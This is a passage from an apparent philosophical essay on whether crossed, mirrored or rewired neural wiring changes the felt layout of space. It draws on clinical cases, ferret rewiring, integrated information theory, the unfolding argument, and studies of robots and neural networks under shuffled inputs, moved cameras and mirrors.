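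People who lose a hemisphere later can see much less of the scene. *Stimulus- and Neural-Referred Visual Receptive Field Properties following Hemispherectomy* (Halbertsma, Haak and Cornelissen, 2019) describes a girl who had a hemisphere removed when she was three and could no longer see one half of the scene. *Bilateral population receptive fields in congenital hemihydranencephaly* (Fracasso, Koenraads and colleagues) describes another patient who, like the German girl, lost nearly all the cortex on the right side before birth and can see well into both halves.

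The right hemisphere is therefore not necessary for seeing things on the left. But these findings again concern what a person can detect and do. The girl's active life makes it reasonable to believe that she sees the two sides as distinct, but her life would look the same if the whole spatial layout of her experience were the reverse of ours.

### Two people whose errors show

Two other people make mistakes because part of their vision is reversed. In 1995, the psychologist Michael McCloskey and colleagues described AH, a university student who often saw an object in the mirror-image position. If a block was on her left, she might say it was on the right and reach for it there, at the correct distance and angle. She sometimes confused up and down in the same way. But she could locate things correctly by touch or sound, which suggested that the problem was in her vision and not in her movements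 or her understanding of direction words.

She usually made these mistakes when the object was still and stayed in view. If it moved, flickered or appeared very briefly, she tended to see it in the right place. McCloskey's team concluded that different visual pathways carry these two kinds of signal and that only the pathway for still, lasting objects was faulty.

In 2022, Gilles Vannuscorps, Albert Galaburda and Alfonso Caramazza described a different problem in Davida, who sees flat shapes with sharp edges in the correct place but the wrong orientation. A letter or an arrow may look flipped, rotated by 90 or 180 degrees about its own centre, or both. Solid objects and very blurred or faint shapes look normal to her. A shape's perceived position and orientation can therefore go wrong separately, and an account of spatial layout needs to explain both.

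These cases are the most direct evidence that the layout of someone's visual experience can be reversed, because both women reported what they saw and their actions agreed with their reports. AH gave the same wrong position when she spoke and when she reached, and a flicker was enough to improve her judgement. Both findings are hard to explain if, as a sceptic could say, things look normal to her and she misjudges where they are.

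But researchers used the mistakes to infer what was wrong, and didn't trace them to a misplaced nerve. So neither case shows that a reversed map in the brain produces reversed experience.

AH never learned to correct for her reversals, yet men with achiasma cope well with a much larger change in the brain. One possible reason is that the men's wiring is consistent. A cell that responds to the right eye's view of things on the right always does so, and the brain can learn what to do with its signal. AH saw some things in the correct place and others in the mirror-image place, so a simple rule such as "reach the other way" would have corrected some of her movements and spoiled others.

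Nora would not make AH's mistakes, because Nora's nerves all cross together, whereas AH's vision conflicts with touch, hearing and even other parts of her vision. AH's case shows that a partial reversal can be detectable in behaviour, as the argument about complete reversals assumes.

### Light in the auditory cortex

A larger change is to send signals from one sense to the brain area that normally handles another. The psychologist William James predicted in 1890 that connecting our eyes to the brain's hearing centres and our ears to its seeing centres would make us "hear the lightning and see the thunder". O'Regan (2013) explains in *Rewired animals and sensory substitution* that this prediction assumes the quality of a sensation depends on which brain area processes the signal.

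Mriganka Sur's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested part of this prediction in newborn ferrets. They damaged the usual targets of the optic fibres and cut off the normal input to the auditory thalamus, which relays signals to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the retina then grew into the auditory thalamus. Pallas, Littman and Moore (1999), in *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections*, found that the connections from the auditory thalamus to the cortex stayed the same, so the auditory cortex received signals from the eyes along its usual route.

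The auditory cortex developed some of the structure of visual cortex, including a map of the visual scene. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) found groups of cells, typical of visual cortex, that responded best to lines at a particular tilt.

Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur rewired only one hemisphere in each ferret to find out whether light reaching this cortex seemed like light or sound. As Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes the test, they trained the animals to go one way for a light that the normal hemisphere processed and the other way for a sound. They then showed a light that only the rewired hemisphere could process. The ferrets went the way they had learned for lights. When the researchers later removed the auditory cortex on that side, the animals behaved as if they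 couldn't see such lights.

Mind Hacks concludes that the ferrets experienced the light as visual. This is plausible, but they had only two choices, and the test shows only that the new light seemed more like the old light than like the sound. The ferrets had also lived with the rewiring since birth. Whenever something moved across the scene, the signals passed from one hemisphere to the other, so the ferrets had many chances to learn that both kinds of signal came from the same things. They could have treated the signals alike even if the signals felt different.

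Some blind people have reported feeling touch when their visual cortex was stimulated. O'Regan recounts experiments in which Ron Kupers, Maurice Ptito and colleagues trained people to use a device that turns camera images into patterns of tingling on the tongue. When the researchers then stimulated the visual cortex with a magnetic coil, people who had been blind from an early age felt tingling on their tongues. According to Kupers and colleagues (2006), the location of the tingling on the tongue depended on which part of the visual cortex was stimulated.

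### Does the cortex dominate or defer?

The philosophers Susan Hurley and Alva Noë (2003) distinguished two possible results of giving part of the cortex a new kind of input. In *cortical dominance*, the area still produces its old kind of experience. In *cortical deference*, the experience takes on the character of the new input. They counted the ferrets as an example of deference.

Phantom limbs are their main example of dominance. Some people who have lost an arm feel a touch on the face in the missing hand as well. The face and the hand have neighbouring areas in the brain's map of touch, and one explanation is that signals from the face spread into the area that used to serve the hand, which still produces a feeling in the hand. This is a closer parallel to Nora than the ferrets are, because a felt location stays the same.

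Age may not explain the difference between the ferrets, which were newborn, and people with phantom limbs, who are usually adults. Some people see colours when they hear sounds, usually from early childhood, and the colours don't turn into sounds as they grow up. If this happens because signals from the ears reach an area for colour, the area has kept its old kind of experience even though the signals began reaching it early in life.

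Hurley and Noë proposed that whether a brain area defers to its new input depends on whether that input becomes part of a loop between sensation and movement. A rewired ferret can turn its head and so change the signals from its eyes in the usual way. A person with a phantom hand can't explore anything with it, so the signals from the face don't become part of a new loop. This explanation is related to the sensorimotor theory of seeing, and it predicts that an area will defer when the subject can use the new signals the way other people use signals from the new sense.

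There are three main objections to drawing this conclusion from the ferrets:

- *The cortex itself changed.* The rewired auditory cortex developed a visual map and groups of cells for tilted lines. Someone who thinks that experience depends only on the brain can say that it became visual because the cortex became more like visual cortex. The loop through the world may have helped to shape it without being part of what makes the experience visual.
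- *The change was not complete.* Jessica Newton and colleagues (2004), in Sur's group, rewired mice in a similar way and taught them to fear a light. Normal mice learn to fear a sound much faster than a light. The rewired mice learned to fear the light about as quickly as mice usually learn to fear a sound, presumably because the auditory pathway kept its strong connections to areas involved in fear. So the input may determine some features of an area's role while its old connections determine others.
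- *The question may be badly put.* O'Regan accepts that the animals see, but denies that any part of the cortex generates experience, whether visual or auditory. On his sensorimotor theory, the auditory cortex has simply come to take part in the way the animals explore the world with their eyes.

O'Regan supports the third objection by noting that felt locations can change too fast for the brain to have rewired itself. When you write, you immediately feel the roughness of the paper at the tip of the pen. In the rubber-hand illusion, people start to feel touches on a fake hand within minutes. These examples show that felt locations can change without new connections growing. But brain activity can change in a fraction of a second, so they don't show that the experience depends on anything outside the head. His stronger claim, that it is a mistake to look for experience in the brain at all,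 relies on the sensorimotor theory, so it isn't independent evidence for that theory.

Even if we accept that the ferrets see with their auditory cortex, we still don't know whether the brain area that receives signals from Nora's left produces experiences like Tom's experiences of things on his left. Deference means that a brain area takes on the character of its input. The ferrets' auditory cortex changed because signals from the eyes have a different structure from signals from the ears. Signals from the left half of a scene have nearly the same structure as signals from the right half, apart from being mirrored, so there is little reason for an area to develop differently when it receives one instead of the other.

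### Which new connections can a brain learn to use?

Researchers can also rewire the brain's output. In a *brain-computer interface*, electrodes record the activity of brain cells and a computer turns it into the movement of a cursor. Researchers can change the rule that connects the cells to the cursor at any time, without cutting any nerves.

Patrick Sadtler and colleagues (2014) did this with two monkeys, recording about 90 cells or small clusters of cells in the part of the brain that controls arm movements. Because these cells don't vary independently, ten numbers were enough to describe most of the patterns in their activity, much as a few numbers can describe the posture of a hand whose fingers tend to bend together. The researchers then changed the rule. Some new rules connected the same ten numbers to the cursor differently, while others required patterns of activity that the cells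 didn't normally produce.

For example, suppose the activities of two cells, a and b, nearly always rise and fall together, and the cursor moves right when a + b is high and left when it is low. If we reverse the rule, so that a high sum moves the cursor left, the monkey only has to use its old "left" pattern to go right. But if the cursor depends on a − b, the monkey has to make one cell active while the other is quiet, which it hardly ever does.

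Sadtler's monkeys learned many rules of the first kind within a few hours but had much more trouble with the second kind. Matthew Golub and colleagues (2018) found that the monkeys did this mostly by reusing their existing patterns of activity for different movements. Emily Oby and colleagues (2019) showed that monkeys could also learn some rules of the second kind, with several days of gradual training. But in a 2025 study, Oby and colleagues challenged monkeys to produce their usual sequences of activity in reverse order, and the animals couldn't do it even with a strong incentive.

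Swapping left and right on the screen is a rule of the first kind. If z stands for the ten numbers and D for the rule that turns them into cursor movements, the mirrored rule is R·D applied to the same z, where R swaps left and right. For each movement, the monkey can reuse the pattern that used to produce the mirror-image movement. It therefore needs no new patterns, though it may not learn the new rule quickly.

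Rats can learn to control a sound with brain cells that normally process vision, so the cells used for this kind of control don't have to belong to a motor area. The Association of American Universities reports that Ryan Neely connected arbitrarily chosen cells in the visual cortex of 12 rats to a device that changed the pitch of a tone. All the rats learned to activate the right cells and keep others quiet to get a sweet drink, and they did equally well in the dark and with the lights on.

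These animals couldn't report how controlling the cursor or the tone felt, but a person can. Sofia Sakellaridi and colleagues (2019) worked with a paralysed volunteer who moved a cursor using cells in an area involved in planning grasps. When they changed how the cells' activity moved the cursor, the volunteer succeeded by aiming somewhere other than the target. When aiming elsewhere couldn't correct for the change, the volunteer failed to adapt. Kohler's goggle wearers did something similar when they told themselves to do the opposite of what their eyes suggested. Correct behaviour returned because the person aimed differently, so the target need not have looked as if it had moved.

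### What the position of a map fixes

When the surgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated points on the brain's map of touch during operations, his patients felt something at the matching part of the body. The felt location could come from the position of the activity in the map or from the particular nerves that arrive and leave there. We can't separate these two explanations in an ordinary adult, but unusual cases separate them to some extent. A man with achiasma sees a lamp on the right as being on the right, whichever side of his brain it activates, and a blind person can feel a tingle on the tongue when a coil stimulates the visual cortex.

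The position of a map matters in other ways. It affects which fibres reach the map as the brain grows, which cells can easily connect, and which abilities a person loses if that part of the brain is damaged. It also determines which cells share a blood supply. Brain scanners measure changes in blood flow and oxygen, so a single patch of cortex in achiasma appears to respond to two places.

All of this fits the view that spatial layout depends on connections and not on position, but it leaves open *which* connections matter. In the man with achiasma, the cells that respond to a lamp on the right must eventually lead to the command for a rightward eye movement, which leaves his brain by the usual nerves. These cells are therefore connected to rightward movement inside his head, and to a lamp on the right and an eye that turns towards it if we include the world. So short-arm and long-arm functionalists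 can agree that the lamp looks to him as it looks to Tom. They can't agree so easily about Nora, because her crossed nerves give her brain states a different role inside her head from the one they have in the world.

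## Do connections inside the brain give space its felt structure?

The cases of unusual wiring suggest that where a thing seems to be depends on connections and not on positions in the brain. But they don't explain why some places seem next to each other and others far apart. The German philosopher Hermann Lotze raised this problem in the nineteenth century. An impulse from one point on the retina is much like an impulse from any other, and nothing in it marks where it started. Neighbouring points may send signals to neighbouring cells, but this doesn't explain why the points seem close together unless someone inside the head can see that the cells are neighbours.

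Lotze answered that each signal comes with a *local sign*, which for vision he linked to eye movements. A light at the edge of our view tends to make our eyes turn towards it, and each point on the retina goes with a turn of a certain size and direction. Points that call for nearly the same turn are neighbours. Stratton's version, in which every place has its own distinctive quality, is less helpful here, because distinct qualities would let us tell places apart without showing us which ones are next to each other.

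### Goggles that scramble the view

We can separate the order of places from their left-right orientation by imagining electronic goggles that send the light meant for each receptor in the eye to a different one. This reassignment, called a *permutation*, is chosen at random and then stays fixed. Left-right reversal is a special permutation that keeps neighbouring receptors together. Nearly all the others separate them, so at first the wearer would see something like the snow on an untuned television.

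In principle, her brain could recover the order. Neighbouring parts of a scene usually have similar brightness, so two receptors whose signals tend to rise and fall together probably receive light from neighbouring places. The vision scientist Jan Koenderink developed this idea in the 1980s, and robots have recovered the layout of their own sensors in a similar way. But these correlations fit a layout and its mirror image equally well, just as you can draw a map from a table of the distances between towns but can't tell from the table whether you have drawn the map or its reflection. To get the orientation right, the wearer needs other information, such as which way to reach.

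Suppose she eventually catches balls as well as anyone. If Lotze is right, the scene should look orderly again once each receptor is linked to the correct eye movement. But if the order of felt space comes from connections among cells in the visual cortex, the scene may still look like snow until those connections change.

### A row of four units

*Integrated information theory*, developed by the psychiatrist Giulio Tononi, locates the order in these connections. It identifies an experience with the structure of causes and effects within a physical system. Haun and Tononi (2019), in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, apply the theory to space. They begin with the experience of looking at an empty sky, where we can pick out "spots" of any size. These spots overlap, combine into larger spots and contain smaller ones. They argue that a grid of cells, each connected to its neighbours, has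 a causal structure with the same pattern.

The theory counts a group of cells only if the group as a whole has causes and effects that we can't reduce to those of its parts. To test this, we cut the group in two and check whether we lose information about what the system was doing a moment ago or will do next. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, give a simple rule for small grids: a group counts if its members form an unbroken patch.

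Take four units in a row, A–B–C–D, each connected to its neighbours. They form 15 possible groups, of which ten are unbroken: A, B, C, D, AB, BC, CD, ABC, BCD and ABCD. The other five have a gap where we can cut them without cutting a connection. The ten groups are related as spots are:

- ABC and BCD overlap, and their overlap, BC, is also a group.
- ABC and BCD combine to make another group, ABCD.
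- ABC contains AB, which contains A.

Haun and Tononi define a spot's location by the spots that contain it and its size by the spots it contains. The distance between two spots depends on the smallest spot that contains both. For AB and BC, that spot is ABC, and for AB and CD, it is the whole row.

We can get all this from the connections without knowing where the units are. If we instead connect A to each of the other three and remove the connections between B and C and between C and D, eleven groups count. But B, C and D are now all equally far from one another, which three places on a line cannot be.

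The simple rule leaves out some groups. For a row of eight units it gives 36, but Haun and Tononi's full calculation gives 133 out of a possible 255. This seems to be because two units on either side of a third both affect it, so they can count as a group without being neighbours. If we allow gaps of one unit, we get exactly 133. There are 7,976 overlaps between pairs of these groups and more than 870,000 among sets of three.

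Haun and Tononi think a particular pattern of overlaps makes space feel extended. When they scrambled the connections, 153 groups counted, but none had the full pattern. Some connections also became inhibitory, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wiring pattern.

### Can silent cells contribute?

All eight units were off in this calculation, but a silent unit can still have effects under the rule that Haun and Tononi used. A unit's input, x, is 1 if the unit is on, plus ¼ for each neighbour that is on. Its probability of being on at the next step is x⁵ / (0.25 + x⁵). A unit that is on therefore has a 97 percent chance of staying on if both its neighbours are on, but only an 80 percent chance if both are off. A neighbour's silence makes a difference because the unit would have behaved differently if the neighbour had been active.

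The theory therefore distinguishes an *inactive* neuron, which could fire, from an *inactivated* one, which can't. A dark sky can feel vast because the grid is intact even though its cells are quiet. If damage destroys part of the grid, the person should lose that part of felt space rather than see a black patch there. This fits reports of people who don't notice losing half their visual field after brain damage, though another explanation is that the brain can no longer detect the loss.

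The similarity between grids and felt space is weaker evidence than it looks. The unbroken patches of any grid overlap as regions of space do, so a match was likely once Haun and Tononi had described felt space as overlapping spots. The match shows that a grid has enough structure to correspond to felt space, but not that the structure is the experience. Haun and Tononi also acknowledge that introspection can't reach individual groups and overlaps, so the match at that level is an inference.

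No one can calculate the full structure for a real brain. Barrett and colleagues point out that the theory's formulas require a system's next state to depend only on its present one, whereas in standard models of the brain it also depends on earlier states. They say no one has computed the theory's measures for any real physical system.

### Making two places seem closer

The theory implies that changing the sideways connections in the visual cortex should change how far apart things look. Song, Haun and Tononi (2017), in *Plasticity in the Structure of Visual Space*, tested this with 30 people. Each person looked straight ahead while two dots, one above the other, flashed together on the right side of the screen 275 times in two minutes. Similar training strengthens sideways connections in cats.

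Before and after the training, a pair of dots appeared briefly on each side of the screen, and participants said which pair had the wider gap between its dots. The researchers varied the gap on the untrained side to find the width that looked equal to the gap on the trained side.

The trained dots looked closer together afterwards. The effect was strongest when they were 4.4 degrees apart. At that separation, their apparent distance shrank by an average of 3.5 percent, or about 0.15 degrees. The researchers expected the separation with the strongest effect to vary between people, since brains differ in size and wiring. When they aligned the results by each person's strongest separation, the average contraction was 7.2 percent. It fell to 2.6 percent when the training dots were 0.4 degrees closer together or further apart than that.

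The 7.2 percent figure is probably too high. Choosing each person's best result from seven noisy measurements will make the average large and the results on either side look worse, even if the separation makes no difference. The 3.5 percent figure is safer, and the original data also showed a significant peak at middle separations.

Song and colleagues didn't measure any connections. They concede that the training may have changed attention or the signals arriving from the eyes, but argue that neither would explain why the effect peaks at a particular separation. They also found that dots just outside the trained positions looked closer together, which a change confined to the trained positions wouldn't explain. These are good reasons to suspect that the sideways connections are responsible.

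But even if those connections did change, this would not favour integrated information theory over functionalism. Stronger connections change how cells affect one another, so a functionalist would also expect experience to change. *Beyond accommodation* (2025) objects to functionalists treating the idea as new, because Tononi's theory has predicted such effects for more than two decades. The theory deserves credit for that prediction, but the prediction doesn't show that its explanation is correct.

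The prediction also needs an extra assumption, because Haun and Tononi's later definition of distance depends on which groups of cells count, and strengthening a connection doesn't obviously change which ones do.

### Measuring the space around a gap

Researchers are now testing integrated information theory's predictions about space against those of rival theories. In an *adversarial collaboration*, supporters of competing theories agree in advance on experiments and each theory's predictions. One of these, the INTREPID project, compares integrated information theory with two theories in which the brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals. Corcoran, Haun and colleagues (2025) set out the differences in *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness*. *Active inference* emphasises actions that reduce uncertainty, such as moving the eyes, while *neurorepresentationalism*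 emphasises models of the world that the brain builds by combining several senses.

One experiment uses the blind spot, which has no receptors because the optic nerve leaves the eye there. If you close one eye, the part of the visual cortex that corresponds to the other eye's blind spot receives no direct signals. Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, plan to have 32 people judge the distance between dots on either side of the blind spot. Integrated information theory predicts that the distance will look different, probably shorter. Active inference predicts no overall distortion but less consistent judgements, and neurorepresentationalism predicts little or no distortion.

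Earlier studies found little or no distortion across the blind spot, which is some evidence against the first prediction. Abbatecola and colleagues will keep the dots away from the blind spot's edges to reduce any effect of the brain filling in the gap. If they also find no distortion, a defender could still argue that the sideways connections in that part of the cortex are normal.

The second experiment avoids this problem by testing people with damage to the visual cortex. *Protocol for measuring the effects of cortical scotoma on visual space perception* (Haun, Monai and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to recruit 24 patients at each of two sites. Each patient will compare distances across the blind area with distances elsewhere. If losing part of the grid removes part of felt space, distances across the blind area should look shorter. This result would be evidence against active inference.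 It would not show that the grid's causal structure is the experience, because the damage also removes information that the brain could use to estimate distance. Both papers describe plans and contain no results from the main experiments.

Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing Integrated Information Theory & Predictive Processing Accounts of Consciousness* (2025) describes a third INTREPID experiment, in which researchers will use light to silence selected neurons in mice performing a visual task. Integrated information theory predicts that disabling neurons can change experience even if they were already inactive. But if a mouse makes a different choice, the activity in its motor nerves must have changed, so supporters of the other theories can look for an explanation in that activity.

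The Cogitate Consortium's larger study, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, doesn't settle this question because it didn't test whether changing the brain's grid of connections changes felt distance. Its 256 participants viewed clearly visible images.

### What the theory implies for Nora and Mira

Haun and Tononi don't discuss crossed nerves or mirrored brains, but their theory implies that Mira, whose brain is a mirror image of Tom's, should see things as he does. If we reflect the row A–B–C–D, it becomes D–C–B–A. The same ten groups count, and they overlap in the same ways. The causal structure hasn't changed, so the experience shouldn't change either.

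This is also true of grids whose connections run one way. *Why does time feel the way it does?* (2024) uses such grids to explain why time seems to flow. Reflecting one of these grids moves its cells but doesn't change the order of causes and effects, whereas reversing its connections would.

Nora's nerves cross outside the part of her brain that the theory associates with her experience. The theory therefore implies that, ignoring differences in what they have learned, a ball on her left looks to her as a ball on the right looks to Tom. But it may also imply that seeing a ball on the left and seeing one on the right are the same experience. In the row of four, the causal structure when only A is on is the mirror image of the structure when only D is on. The two structures match part for part, so on this theory they are the same experience.

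Left and right could still feel different if the grid is connected to something lopsided, such as the areas that control a person's dominant hand. This idea is close to Chalmers's view that leftish and rightish experiences have no special character of their own. It also faces Cutter's objection that a flash on the left plainly looks different from one on the right.

More surprisingly, the theory implies that two circuits can do the same job but differ in whether they support an experience of extended space, because their inner connections differ. *Of maps and grids* describes two artificial systems that turn towards a bright dot. Both represent where the dot is, and neuroscience can fully explain how each one works. But a map of the visual field need not have the sideways connections of a grid. On Haun and Tononi's account, a map without them wouldn't support an experience of extended space,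 however well the system found the dot. If this is correct, behaviour doesn't fix the spatial layout of experience. The architecture claim can still hold if architecture is described finely enough to include inner causes and effects, since the two systems differ in these.

### The unfolding argument

Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued in 2019 that we could never test such a difference. Their *unfolding argument* relies on the fact that, for any limited period, a network with loops can be replaced by one without loops that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.

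We can unfold the row of four by making a separate copy of it for each moment. To reproduce three steps, we need four layers of four units, one for the start and one for each step. Each unit after the first layer receives connections from the copies of itself and its neighbours in the previous layer, with the same strengths as before. The last layer then behaves as the original row would after three steps, but no signal returns to a unit that helped to produce it. According to integrated information theory, a network without loops isn't conscious as a whole.

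Suppose we unfold an entire brain. For as long as the copy lasts, it will say that the sky looks vast and that two trained dots look closer together. The theory implies that only the original has these experiences, yet no report or choice distinguishes the two. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories of this kind are either false or beyond scientific testing. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) argues that the difficulty arises because the process that supposedly produces consciousness doesn't have to go with any particular behaviour.

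Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun replied that the argument relies on a functionalist or behaviourist idea of what counts as evidence. Each of us knows from our own case that we have experiences, and we know something about their structure. On their approach, we first develop a theory that fits human experience and human brains, then use it to judge systems whose reports we can't take at face value.

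Michael Herzog, Aaron Schurger and Doerig answered that first-person experience can't rescue the theory. If we unfolded Tononi's brain into a copy without loops, the copy would also claim to know from its own case that space feels extended, and would offer the same arguments for the theory. Tononi can reply that he has the experience and the copy only produces the words. This is a fair answer to how he knows he is conscious, but it doesn't show that loops make the difference, because he has never been without them.

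Indirect testing is still a reasonable strategy. Physicists accept what general relativity implies about the inside of a black hole, although nobody can report back from there, because the theory has succeeded elsewhere where its rivals failed. We could come to trust integrated information theory for the same reason, but its predictions about felt distance haven't yet had that kind of success. Its most distinctive prediction is also the hardest to test. Haun and Tononi expect that disabling the sideways connections would end the experience of space even if every cell kept firing as before. But the signals to the mouth would then also be the same, so the person would still say that the sky looked vast.

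Functionalists who think that inner steps matter have a similar problem, since reports can't confirm the differences in experience that their view allows. One could use Chalmers's dancing qualia argument against them by imagining someone who is switched between a circuit and its unfolded copy while she insists that nothing has changed.

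## What can rewired robots and neural networks show?

With a few lines of code, an engineer can unfold an artificial neural network or cross all its connections, which nobody can do to a living brain. She can also undo the change, restore the network's memory exactly, and run the same input again. Because she can read the value of every unit at every step, she can see where the network corrects for a reversal, whereas psychologists have to guess where this happens in people wearing reversing goggles. Machines are therefore the cleanest test of how behaviour and organisation are related, but a much poorer test of experience, because we don't know whether any of them has it.

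### Swapping two hidden units

A small network might have two inputs, two hidden units (the units between input and output) and one output unit. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and adds up the results. The hidden units' weights are [[1,2],[3,4]], with one row for each unit, and the output unit's weights are [5,6]. If the input is (1,1), the hidden units produce 1 + 2 = 3 and 3 + 4 = 7, and the output is 5×3 + 6×7 = 57.

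We now swap the two hidden units along with their outgoing weights, so the weights become [[3,4],[1,2]] and [6,5]. The hidden units produce 7 and 3, and the output is 6×7 + 5×3, which is 57 again. The outputs match for every other input too, because we have only changed the order of the terms we add. A layer of ten hidden units has 3,628,800 possible orders, and the network gives the same outputs in all of them. But if we swap the hidden units and leave their outgoing weights in place, the output changes to 5×7 + 6×3 = 53.

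The first swap, like the mirroring of Mira's brain, moves the parts but keeps their connections. Crossing the two input leads changes the connections, so the input (1,0), which originally gives 23, now gives 34. Exchanging the columns of the hidden weights compensates for the crossing and restores the output to 23.

A network with no hidden units and the weights [23,34] gives the same output as the original for every input, including 57 for (1,1). Pelczar thinks a brain's mental properties depend only on the relation between its inputs and outputs, so on his view removing a hidden layer in this way would not change a mind. Functionalists who think the inner steps also matter would count this network as different from the original, but they would still count the original and its swapped version as the same.

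### Does software have a left side?

Lee allowed that the physical arrangement of a brain might affect its experience, but this idea is hard to apply to a program. The "first" hidden unit is first only in a list. A computer can store neighbouring items of the list far apart, move them between runs or spread them over several chips, so the order of the list doesn't correspond to any direction in space. Swapping two hidden units therefore doesn't create a mirror image of anything, and someone who thinks that a mirrored brain has reversed experience has no reason to expect the swap to reverse experience too.

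The idea does apply to hardware. In *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, Özkural (2018) suggests that if electrical signals are a crucial part of experience, a circuit's precise geometry could matter. The closest machine counterpart of Mira would then be a computer with mirror-image chips. But on this view, a program's experience could also change whenever the computer moved its data, even though the program ran exactly as before. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to think that physical arrangement doesn't matter in brains either. A defender of physical arrangement can reply that the experience, if there is any, belongs to the chips and not to the program.

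### Finding space without labels

In 1997, David Pierce and Benjamin Kuipers described how a robot could learn the arrangement of its sensors without being told where they were. Their simulated robot had a ring of distance sensors, but its learning program received only a list of unlabelled numbers. The program treated sensors with similar readings as close together and arranged them in a plane on that basis, which recovered the ring. It then tried out motor commands and measured how the pattern of readings shifted, which identified the commands that turned the robot and those that drove it forward.

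As with the scrambling goggles, a mirror-image layout would have fitted the readings equally well. Trying out the motors doesn't show which ring is correct, because reflecting the ring also reverses the direction in which the pattern seems to shift around it. The program would record each turn as going the opposite way on its map, and the robot would drive just as well.

Suppose we cross all the robot's sensor and motor leads before it starts learning. If the program treats all its leads alike, it will learn the same network it would otherwise have learned, but with the leads reordered, apart from chance differences. The robot will therefore be like Mira. To build a robot like Nora, we would have to give the program some built-in difference between the two sides, as human brains have.

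In 2003, David Philipona, Kevin O'Regan and Jean-Pierre Nadal showed how an agent could work out how many dimensions space has. They used the mathematician Henri Poincaré's idea that we can undo a change of position by moving, but not other changes. Suppose an agent slides along a rail and senses a lamp that can also slide along the rail and can change in brightness, and assume the lamp doesn't look dimmer from further away. If only the agent moves, its sensations vary in one way. If only the lamp changes, they vary in two ways, position and brightness. If both change, they still vary in only two ways, because moving the agent has the same effect as moving the lamp. Adding the first two counts and subtracting the third gives the number of ways that movement can compensate for, 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, so the agent can conclude that its space has one dimension.

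Later researchers replaced this calculation with learning. In *Unsupervised Emergence of Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction* (2018), an agent learns to use the state of its motors to predict what it will sense. This encourages it to find spatial structure, because it can treat two arm postures as one if they put a sensor in the same place and so lead to the same sensation in any surroundings. *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction* (2019) reports that, as a by-product of such prediction, an agent can also learn which places are neighbours and how far apart they are. However, *Learning agent's spatial configuration from sensorimotor invariants* (2018) acknowledges that the structure its agent discovers mixes spatial facts with others, such as the setting of a camera's aperture, which changes what the camera senses without moving it.

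Yujin Tang and David Ha went further in 2021 and built agents that kept working after their inputs were shuffled. They gave every input its own copy of the same small network, which also received the agent's previous action. Each copy could then identify its input's role from how the signal changed with the agent's actions. The agent combined the copies' messages in a way that ignored their order, just as 3 + 7 equals 7 + 3. Only the inputs could change places, which is half of Nora's crossing.

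All these agents recover relations among sensations and movements, as we would expect from O'Regan's sensorimotor theory. But this doesn't show that anything seems near or far to the agents. Surveying software also calculates where things are from measured relations, and few people think it experiences the landscape.

### Moving the camera

Most robots built recently don't learn their own layout in this way. Roboticists train a *policy*, usually a large neural network that turns camera images, a written instruction and the positions of the robot's joints into movements. The policy learns from recordings of successful movements, often made with the camera fixed in one place.

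In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran three policies on 1,000 simulated cases with the original camera view, with the camera moved from the start, and with the camera moved during the task.

| Policy | Original view | Moved from the start | Moved during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

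A person wearing goggles does worst at first and improves with practice. These policies had no chance to improve because nobody retrained them for the new view. They did slightly better when the camera moved during the task than when it had moved from the start, because the robot had already made progress with the old view. In 106 cases, X-VLA succeeded with the original view and with the mid-task move but failed when the camera had moved from the start. In 74 of those failures, the robot's hand never came within 18 centimetres of the target.

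X-VLA and HiMem-WAM succeed about equally often with the original camera view, but only HiMem-WAM copes well when the camera moves. Similar performance under normal conditions can therefore be misleading. The behaviour claim requires the policies to match in what they would do in other situations too, and these two don't.

*From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) explains why small shifts can cause such trouble. A standard policy receives images from the camera's point of view but must output movements relative to the robot's base. It has to learn to convert between the two, and it tends to memorise a conversion that works for one camera position. The paper's model predicts the movement relative to the camera, separately estimates where the camera is, and combines the two by a fixed calculation. An engineer could therefore read the estimate to see whether the model had corrected for a turned camera.

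But this estimate could not represent left-right goggles, because it accounts for every strange picture by a change in the camera's position or angle. Such a change can give the picture a half turn, as Stratton's lenses did, but can never produce a mirror image.

According to *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026), when only a robot's camera moves, the robot's next movement should stay the same, because the objects around it have not moved, but its prediction of its next image should change. Since only part of such a system should change with the view, this is another reason to doubt that there must be a single answer to whether a goggle wearer's vision has "turned back".

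### Mirrors in the room and mirrors in the data

Robots can make mistakes about where things are even when their leads haven't been crossed. A mirror placed in front of a robot adds reflected objects to the scene without reversing the robot's vision. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) reports that π0.5's success rate on four real tasks fell from 77.5 percent to 52.5 percent with an upright mirror and to 27.5 percent with a mirror on the table top. Collisions with the mirror don't fully explain the drop, because tests with matching panels controlled for them, and the robots sometimes seemed to aim at the reflections. Each task had only ten trials per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain.

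Training on mirrored recordings is a closer parallel to Nora. *MirrorDuo* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) flips the camera images, the robot's recorded position and its movements together. If E is the matrix that changes the sign of the left-right coordinate, a hand pose X becomes E·X·E, so a hand position 10 centimetres to the left becomes one 10 centimetres to the right, and a clockwise twist becomes an anticlockwise one. A policy trained on both the original and mirrored recordings should become roughly equivariant under reflection, the condition a core must meet for a full crossing to go unnoticed.

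Researchers trained policies on 200 recordings, all from one side of a table, and tested them on the mirrored arrangement. On one simulated task, their best policy succeeded 95 percent of the time on the original side and 93 percent on the mirrored side. On a harder task involving coffee, all the methods succeeded in only about a third of attempts on the mirrored side.

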